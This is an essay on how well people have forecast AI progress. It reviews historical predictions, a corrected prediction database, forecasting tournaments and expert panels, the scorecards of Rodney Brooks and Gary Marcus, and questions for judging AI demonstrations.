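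Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that computers were poor at pattern recognition, judgement and insight, and that these might require a different type of machine. Two years later he wrote that research on artificial neurons was important but unlikely to produce spectacular results within a decade or two. In the same 1961 discussion, McCarthy told Pierce that his picture of computers was static, and Minsky bet that an existing machine, the IBM 704, could read print faster than a person if properly programmed. Pierce called these nice bets but asked, "how long do we have to wait?"

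The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial critique in a 1965 report, which denied that early successes on simple problems were first steps towards general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected the report to be badly informed, but concluded that it was largely correct for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he can't know how it would have read to someone who hadn't seen the next fifty years.

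Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, are more doubtful that anyone could have told at the time whose predictions to trust. They compare Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field. The organisers' proposal said that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Some of the organisers had built computers or programming languages, and they had a record of solving problems that looked similar. Computers already did arithmetic that only skilled people could do, so there was little reason to suspect that understanding English would be much harder. Dreyfus had no background in AI. Armstrong and his co-authors argue that the organisers should have been the better guides by every reasonable measure,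 but that Dreyfus turned out to be the better one.

Shannon, one of the sceptics, was also one of the four organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI. A forecaster in the early 1960s couldn't have relied on credentials, because there were eminent people on both sides, and would have had to read their arguments. Being a sceptic wasn't enough either. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book against AI that used a theorem of mathematical logic to argue that machine intelligence was impossible. Muehlhauser stopped reading it after four chapters. Shannon and Dreyfus did better because they named particular things that computers couldn't do and explained why more of the same work might not fix them.

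### The database of 95 predictions

Because individual stories are easy to pick selectively, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI. Two researchers had compiled it for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of the predictions, 95 were about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the source gave a range.

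The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 (36%) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A popular explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work sound important with little risk of embarrassment before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory failed, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

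They drew their most damaging conclusions from two comparisons that turned out to be faulty. The predictions of experts looked almost identical to those of non-experts, which suggested that expertise added nothing. Both also looked like the 15 predictions that had already failed, which suggested that the newer forecasts probably shared the flaws of the old ones.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. One of its eight columns on how people had arrived at their predictions was called "expert authority", and an entry there apparently meant that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. In that column, 62 predictions had an entry and 33 did not, exactly the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in the paper. AI researchers who used a model or gave an argument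 were therefore counted as non-experts, and Darrach, the Life journalist, was counted as an expert. Rodney Brooks, Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, so the paper had to some extent compared people with themselves.

Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. It came four years after the original paper, and the 2014 study of famous predictions had repeated the finding in the meantime. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by group:

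| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although the numbers are small. The recount removes the evidence that experts predict no better than laypeople, but it doesn't establish that they predict well. The predictions still disagree widely and still cluster overall, since neither finding depends on the faulty column. However, the cluster looks weaker than before. In the recount, it takes a fifteen-year window to capture 36% of the predictions, and much of the cluster comes from AGI researchers and futurists.

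AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AGI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all the ten-year predictions have failed, but only two thirds of the twenty-year ones and one third of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions therefore make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions. If people keep making the same mix of predictions, the failed ones should have shorter timelines on average than the full set. The two looked alike in the database, so the later predictions must have differed from the earlier ones, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

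Even if forecasters really did keep saying "about twenty years", that could be reasonable. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, will always put the even-odds date 23 years away. But it would be a mistake never to lower the 3%, because if that figure had been right since 1956, the probability of seeing no AGI in the following 70 years would be only 12%.

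### How far "they were wrong before" carries over

Every AGI prediction whose date has passed has failed, because AGI has not arrived. The 15 failures in the database all follow from that one fact, so they should not be counted as 15 separate pieces of evidence. The database would contain the same failures whether AGI arrives in 2035 or 2135.

The people who made the predictions weren't independent either. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person from the database, which left 65 entries (*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*). Muehlhauser traced 46 of these to three sources: 5 to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close circle of futurists who met on 1990s mailing lists, and 23 to interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists had co-founded the institute that commissioned the database. Researchers with other contacts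 might have collected quite different predictions.

The early failures show that able people can confidently predict that AGI is near when it is at least half a century away. This lowers the likelihood ratio of a new prediction. In an example with invented numbers, leading researchers have a 0.9 probability of announcing that AGI is near if it really is. A forecaster who knew nothing of the 1960s might put the probability of the same announcement at 0.2 if AGI were far. The ratio would be 4.5, which would raise a 20% forecast to 53%. After reading the history, the forecaster might change the 0.2 to 0.6. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the 20% forecast would rise only to 27%.

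Past failures make new predictions of imminent AGI weaker evidence that it is near, but they don't make them evidence that it is far away. Such predictions would be evidence of that only if researchers were more likely to make them when AGI is far away than when it is close.

A failed prediction counts more against a new one that repeats its reasoning. Many early researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Someone who now infers general ability from success at one difficult intellectual task is making much the same inference, so the old failure counts heavily against it. That failure counts less against a forecast based on how well AI does a wide range of ordinary jobs.

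Published predictions also lean early. Most early AI papers gave no date, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to give one. In the cleaned database, all six predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, while the median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years. Later surveys produced median dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, though the difference ranged from 2 years earlier to 23 years later. Some of the bias comes from who joins the field. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* (2020), the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside both AI and futurism.

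AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that the preference for publishing early dates makes the median prediction less than a decade too early, and that optimists' tendency to become experts makes it around two decades earlier still. A forecaster shouldn't simply add both corrections to a predicted date. AGI researchers may expect earlier dates partly because they know more. The estimates also come from predictions that mostly looked decades ahead, so they don't justify adding thirty years to a forecast of AGI in 2030.

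### A starting point from the record

Since the predictions are such poor evidence, a forecaster can instead start from the plain fact that people have tried to build human-level AI since 1956 and have not succeeded. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula for such cases, the rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After *n* years of failure, the probability of success within the next *m* years is:

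m / (n + m + 1)

After 70 years without success, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of AGI in the next ten years of 10/(70 + 10 + 1), or 12%. But the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for 1956. If that chance was 1%, the 1 in the denominator becomes 99 and the probability falls to 10/179, or 6%. Seventy years of failure then lower the chance of success in any one year only from 1% to 0.6%. The forecast therefore depends less on the 70 years of failure than on the forecaster's initial estimate of how hard the problem was.

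The starting year matters too. Someone who thinks that serious attempts began in 2012, when neural networks started their current run of success, gets 40% from Laplace's version and 8% from the more modest one. Research effort has also grown so much that one recent year may be worth many early ones, which is a reason to start with a higher probability. A range of 6% to 12% for the next ten years is therefore a reasonable starting point, before considering anything AI can now do, but the record doesn't rule out one well outside that range. Armstrong and Sotala likewise concluded that forecasters should be much less certain about any date. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a guide for readers of Nick Bostrom's book, advised against being confident that human-level AI would take less than 30 years or that it would take more than a hundred.

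## What scored forecasts show, including the sceptics' own

Most predictions of human-level AI from before 2016 were vague, looked decades ahead and came from people who volunteered them. Since 2019, several organisations have asked large groups precise questions, such as what score AI will reach on a named test by a given date, and then checked the answers. The results show which kinds of question lead forecasters to expect too much or too little of AI. Two prominent sceptics, Rodney Brooks and Gary Marcus, have also published dated predictions, which can be scored in the same way.

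### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in scored tournaments, and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on well-known tests, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

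| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a probability of 2.3% do sometimes happen, but all four results exceeded what either group thought likely. The misses aren't independent, though, because better language models raised the scores on all four tests. Anyone who failed to foresee that improvement would have been wrong on all four.

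The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. The olympiad result favours them by a likelihood ratio of 8.6/2.3, or 3.7, which would raise the trust in them from 50% to 79% for someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022. But the experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, where they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual total of 0.01 million. So the experts may have done better on AI only because they were more optimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

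The organisers also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Extending a trend to AGI is harder because there is no agreed measure of progress towards it. But anyone forecasting a benchmark score should start from the trend and have a reason for departing from it.

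### Benchmarks and other measures on Metaculus

An older set of forecasts also underestimated benchmark scores. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting website Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) divided them into four types: benchmark scores, computing power, the number of papers in various branches of machine learning, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

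The forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, while those of computing power and the number of papers were too high. The economic forecasts were slightly too high, but by so little that it could have been chance. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias across the 69 questions.

That pattern would fit a world in which AI quickly masters well-defined tests but changes little else. Prieto is wary of this reading because some of the other measures have little to do with AI progress. One question was about the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT appeared or soon afterwards, so they provide little evidence about the boom that followed.

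The forecasts weren't very accurate either. Under the scoring rule Prieto used, someone who spreads their probability evenly over the whole range of possible answers gets zero. The tournament's forecasts averaged 0.7, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about three in ten scored below zero. Forecasts that were too high were often far too high. Results landed below the forecasts' 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, results would have landed between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

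Metaculus users haven't always underestimated AI. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions found weak, inconclusive signs that users had expected too much progress. Prieto found no bias in either direction in a set of 34 questions from 2019 and 2020.

### A one-year forecast by people who expect AGI soon

The website AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, so they were far from a random sample. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About three quarters reported some experience in AI, though usually five years or less.

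| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts set the level of 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
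| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents predicted benchmark scores well, with Cybench as the main exception. Some had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny. The respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they knew companies worked hard to raise them.

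The respondents' largest error was on revenue. They were more enthusiastic about AI than nearly anyone else, yet they expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. The starting value was out of date because it used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But many of the forecasts would have been too low even with that starting value. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling from $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion, while actual revenue grew almost fivefold.

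The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had reasoned, when forecasting the weapons rating, that models wouldn't invent truly new threats. They were probably right, but a model could also reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

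### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panellists forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

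- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

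The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' answers imply a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median probability and the median date may come from different people. The definition is also strict. AI that was still mediocre in one occupation, or that cost six times as much as a person, would not count as AGI.

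After readers pointed out a mistake, the institute reworded its first report on the panel, which had said that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030. In that scenario AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The panellists had in fact forecast what share of the panel would choose that scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The 23% is therefore not the probability of near-AGI by 2030, because someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario should answer 23% even if they think it has no chance of winning the most votes.

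Some of the panel's short-term forecasts have already proved too low. In the eighth wave, panellists forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete with an 80% success rate. The record when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, which exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months of the year left.

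The same thing had happened in the fourth wave, in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the score forecast for the end of 2030. But a reader noted that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low, but only by about three problems.

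Individual specialists have had similar trouble. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports its author's forecast, made early in 2026, that the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the author had adjusted upwards from the long-run trend, which pointed to slightly less than 20. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, and the author soon thought the adjustment too small.

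In 2022, superforecasters were more doubtful than experts about AI progress. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first and eighth waves, the superforecasters moved further than the experts towards expecting AI to have a large impact by 2040. By spring 2026, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than experts for AGI, and for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (2028, compared with the experts' 2030). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the ninth wave, both groups thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Nobody can check that forecast for a long time.

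### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most, he said something would happen "no earlier than" a given year; in others, he said it would happen "by" a given year, or not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions have held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

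| Prediction | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo operated in five at the end of 2025 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area of a US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
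| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Less than 8.5% in 2025 |
| A laboratory demonstration of a robot carrying a package from a vehicle into a house | No earlier than 2025 | None by mid-2026 |
| Deployed conversational agents with long-term context | 2025 | Not achieved, in Brooks's judgement |

A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if progress is faster than expected. If electric cars never reach 30% of sales, Brooks will still be right. This is why he can call his record good and himself too optimistic. It also makes his record hard to compare with a survey, where a forecaster loses points for errors in either direction. In the 2022 tournament, predicting no change beat most individuals, and a list of "no earlier than" dates has much the same advantage.

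Brooks's predictions were still informative in 2018, because influential people disagreed with them. He keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives made about self-driving cars, mostly around 2017. Eighteen have come due, and none has come true. A forecaster who listened to Brooks on this subject would have done much better than one who listened to the companies.

The taxi prediction for 2032 is the most awkward for him. He admits that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" eight years early, but he doesn't count it as a miss. In January 2025 he introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where a company seems to have delivered what it promised but has people helping behind the scenes. He has evidence that Waymo fits this category. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars asked remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights,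 and a backlog of requests left cars blocking junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

The distinction matters to anyone forecasting Waymo's profits, but Brooks introduced it after the service appeared. He now counts services that rely on remote staff when judging another of his predictions, that driverless taxis would reach 50 large US cities no earlier than 2028. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, his main remaining defence would be that Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. An outside judge would probably mark the 2032 prediction at least partly wrong.

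Brooks is open about other things he missed. He predicted that something big would follow deep learning, and that somebody had already published the key idea, but he did not know it would be language models. He calls the 2023 date lucky. He also failed to foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or 38% a year. He nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about it.

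In mid-2026, Brooks stopped maintaining the long tables of his predictions because few dates remained and many technologies had gone in unexpected directions (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). He settled seven predictions early. Six were "no earlier than" predictions that he now considers safe. For example, Waymo would have to expand from about ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove his taxi prediction wrong. The seventh, that space-tourism companies would fly customers on suborbital trips more than once a week by 2026, failed because both companies had paused their flights. Nineteen predictions remain, none of them due before 2030.

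He will go on reviewing five newer predictions, which he first posted in March 2025 and which run to 1 January 2036. In Brooks's *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, they are:

1. Successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly, and will matter mainly for materials and physics.
2. Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and how often humans have to intervene will determine whether they make money.
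3. Robots in actual use will remain far less dexterous than human hands, and walking humanoids will stay unsafe near people unless engineers invent new mechanical systems.
4. Researchers will develop several promising alternatives to today's artificial neurons, without a clear winner.
5. Language models will need to explain which data led to their outputs, and companies will compete over mechanisms that keep the models under control.

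These predictions are harder to score than the 2018 list, since Brooks gives no probabilities and hasn't said how much dexterity would prove him wrong. They would also do little to settle a dispute about AGI, because if AGI means matching people at mental work, it could arrive in 2032 while robot hands were still clumsy. Most of his 2018 predictions would do little to settle it either. He has a good record on how long machines take to work reliably in streets and homes, but that is weak evidence about what software can do in office work.

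### Gary Marcus's predictions

Marcus predicts more about AI itself. In May 2022, after Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus offered to bet against him in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. His first offer was $100,000, according to The Next Web (2022). He listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, starting with watching a film and accurately explaining what was going on. Those predictions are still open.

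In March 2024, Marcus made seven predictions for the year, including that there would be seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, no robust solution to models making things up, and only modest profits. In *Review of past predictions*, he judges all seven to be pretty much right, with OpenAI's o3 model as a possible exception. A critic who checked them at his request gave him 3.25 out of seven. The critic counted more than 20 models at the level of GPT-4, and argued that the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were a massive advance under a name other than GPT-5.

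Marcus reasonably replied that the critic had given him no credit for GPT-5. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of its release before 2025 at 76%, so his forecast that it wouldn't appear was a clear success against the consensus. But "no massive advance" was broader than "no GPT-5", and a reader who relied on it would have been unprepared for the reasoning models. The two scores differ so much mainly because Marcus hadn't specified in advance how to judge words such as "massive" and "modest".

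Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, at three levels of confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. A 94% success rate is about what high confidence should produce, but many of these predictions were easy. One was that AGI would not arrive in 2025. An enthusiast who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving that year would have given this prediction a 90% chance of being correct. If Marcus gave it 100%, the outcome favours him over the enthusiast by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. He also predicted that unreliability and hallucinations would "continue to haunt" AI, which would be true even if the problems shrank by 90%.

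His financial forecasts have been less accurate. Reviewing 2024, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round, let alone at a valuation above $150 billion. He then suggested, with medium confidence, that the valuations of major AI companies might start to fall in 2025, but they rose. His prediction that profits would stay modest or non-existent was more accurate, but someone who took it as a sign of weak demand would have missed the fivefold growth in revenue.

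Marcus has also tended to underestimate how quickly developers would fix particular faults. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander revisited Marcus's lists of questions that early GPT models got wrong and found that later models soon answered most of them correctly. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. A forecaster can accept both points. A model's failure at a particular task is a poor basis for predicting what next year's models will fail at. It is safe to predict that models will still make some mistakes of this kind, but that barely narrows down when AGI will arrive.

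His most useful forecast is a bet from December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks and on a panel of judges. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

- follow the plot of a new film, and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts
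- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-quality books
- write Oscar-quality screenplays
- make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. In an ordinary bet, Brundage's odds would make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning (20,000/22,000). Marcus would need to be only 9% sure, so his acceptance is weak evidence of what he believes. Both men also promised to donate the same sums whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charities.

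In September 2026, Marcus, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". The judges haven't ruled, but that count looks too low, at least for the bet's last task, which requires AI to translate proofs from 20 papers without a single failure. Two months after Marcus's article, Alpöge and Claude used the proof checker Lean to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and completing the task no longer seems far off. Prize-winning books and screenplays will probably be harder, both to write and to judge.

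Marcus had better grounds for doubting Musk's forecasts. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply. Marcus forecasts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

### Which way the errors run

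| Type of question | Usual error | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores and contests | Forecasts too low | The 2022 tournament, Metaculus, LEAP |
| AI companies' revenue | Too low | AI Digest |
| Computing power and number of papers | Too high | Metaculus |
| Public concern about technology | Too high | AI Digest |
| New physical technology in everyday use | Too high | The 2022 tournament, Brooks |
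| AGI within a year or two | Too high | Musk |

The evidence is strongest for benchmarks. The 2022 tournament, the AI Digest survey and LEAP's programming question provide ten results that can be compared with a median forecast. Nine were above the median, two of them only barely. If the forecasts had been unbiased and the results independent, the chance of nine or more would be about 1%. But the same few models produced most of the results, so they aren't independent, and the evidence of bias is weaker than that figure suggests. Bets show a similar tendency. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that in August 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt conceded a bet against AI writing a paper good enough for a prestigious journal.

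This may be partly because researchers create tests that current models fail but that seem within reach, and companies then work to raise their scores on the popular ones. No company can do the same for the price of hydrogen or the number of people who worry about technology. When a benchmark forecast is too low, the forecaster may therefore have underestimated companies' effort on that test more than AI progress in general. Revenue is the main exception to this explanation, because customers have to decide to pay.

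Longer horizons don't clearly make these errors worse. Prieto found no difference in accuracy between questions that closed less than a year before their answer and those that closed about two years before. The three-year forecasts from 2022 missed by more than AI Digest's one-year forecasts, but the two groups of forecasters were very different, and the later group had seen ChatGPT. LEAP's time-horizon forecast looked too low within weeks. Only Brooks's record covers more than a few years, so the others can't show how well anyone predicts AI a decade ahead.

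Forecasters who expect to be surprised in a particular direction should adjust their forecasts now. For a benchmark, they should start from the trend, raise the median somewhat and assign more probability to very high scores. This doesn't justify moving an AGI forecast earlier by the same proportion. Forecasts for robots in homes should move later, and an AGI forecast should include some of that delay if its definition of AGI includes physical work.

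### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The 2022 tournament was partly designed to test whether the people who were best at forecasting the next year also agreed about the next thirty. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The AI Digest survey allows a more direct test, because respondents also said when they expected machines to outdo human workers at everything. Those who expected this after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance.

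These results don't show that all long-run views are equally good. One year of questions, or 38 questions on mixed subjects, may be too little to separate people whose accuracy differs only slightly. Scores on short-run forecasts may also never settle which view is right, because two people could forecast every benchmark score correctly for years and still be decades apart on AGI. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was at one point around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who expects it to take several decades. They differ largely over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI.

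A sceptic's good record on annual predictions is also limited as evidence about when AGI will arrive. Marcus was right that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2025, but nearly everyone who expects it in 2035 was right about that too. Sceptics and people who expect AGI in 2035 disagree about whether AI will soon take over whole jobs, or succeed at tasks where no program can check its answers, so forecasts on those questions could distinguish between them.

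A more relevant question from the 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour, and someone who trusted both groups equally should raise their trust in the experts from 50% to 90%. If he doesn't, the ratio will be 0.99/0.91, or 1.09, in the superforecasters' favour, and the same person should raise their trust in the superforecasters only from 50% to 52%.

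## How to examine a demonstration

How much a demonstration should move a forecast depends mostly on how easily the same result could have occurred if AGI were far away. Six questions help a forecaster judge this. Asking them in order saves time, because a bad answer to an early question often makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. Who chose the task, and when?
2. How many attempts did the system make?
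3. What did people contribute?
4. Was the setting simpler than the real one?
5. Could the answer have been in the training data?
6. Can an outsider check the result, or repeat it?

The answers affect how far a demonstration should move a forecast. In the invented example used earlier, a system had a 0.3 probability of succeeding at a hard task if AGI was near and 0.1 if it was far, so success in a single announced attempt raised the forecast that AGI was near from 20% to 43%.

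### How each answer changes the weight

Choosing which task to show after seeing the results is as selective as choosing the best of many attempts at one task. If a company tries twenty tasks of this difficulty once each and shows the public one that worked, the forecast should rise only to 22%, just as it would for one success in twenty tries at the same task. The best tasks are those that someone outside the company picked before the system tried them. A critic who tries fifty puzzles on a model and publishes the one it got wrong has also shown very little.

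If the number of attempts is secret, a forecaster has to look for indirect evidence of it, such as the number of similar problems the system failed to solve or the total cost of the project, since the cost of the successful attempt alone is no help.

People can contribute before the attempt by choosing an approach, during it by giving hints, or afterwards by picking the best output and repairing it. Brooks holds that most successful AI systems rely on a person to make up for their mistakes. Often this is the user, who might pick the one useful page from a list of search results. Sometimes the company hides the helpers. A large online retailer ran supermarkets where customers could take what they wanted and walk out, and a computer system seemed to work out the bill. According to Brooks, remote workers were spending an hour or more per customer watching videos to see what had gone into the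 basket.

Helping a system makes its demonstration more likely to succeed whether AGI is near or far. If hints raise the two probabilities in the example to 0.8 and 0.6, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.33 and the forecast rises only to 25%.

A simplified setting has a similar effect, because the result is good evidence about the simplified task but weaker evidence about the real one. No unexpected piece ever appears on a chessboard, while a car on a public road may meet a blizzard or a sheet of styrofoam. A forecaster should ask what the demonstrators removed from the task, such as bad weather or security defences, and what they supplied, such as a list of promising places to start.

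Even a small chance that the answer was in the training data makes a result much weaker evidence. Suppose that chance is 10%, and that a system that has seen the answer succeeds 90% of the time. The probability of success becomes 0.36 if AGI is near and 0.18 if it is far, so the ratio is 2 and the forecast rises to 33% instead of 43%. If AGI is far, half of all successes come from systems that had seen the answer. This problem doesn't arise if nobody had solved the task when the model's training ended. If the system can search the internet, the forecaster also has to ask whether it looked the answer up.

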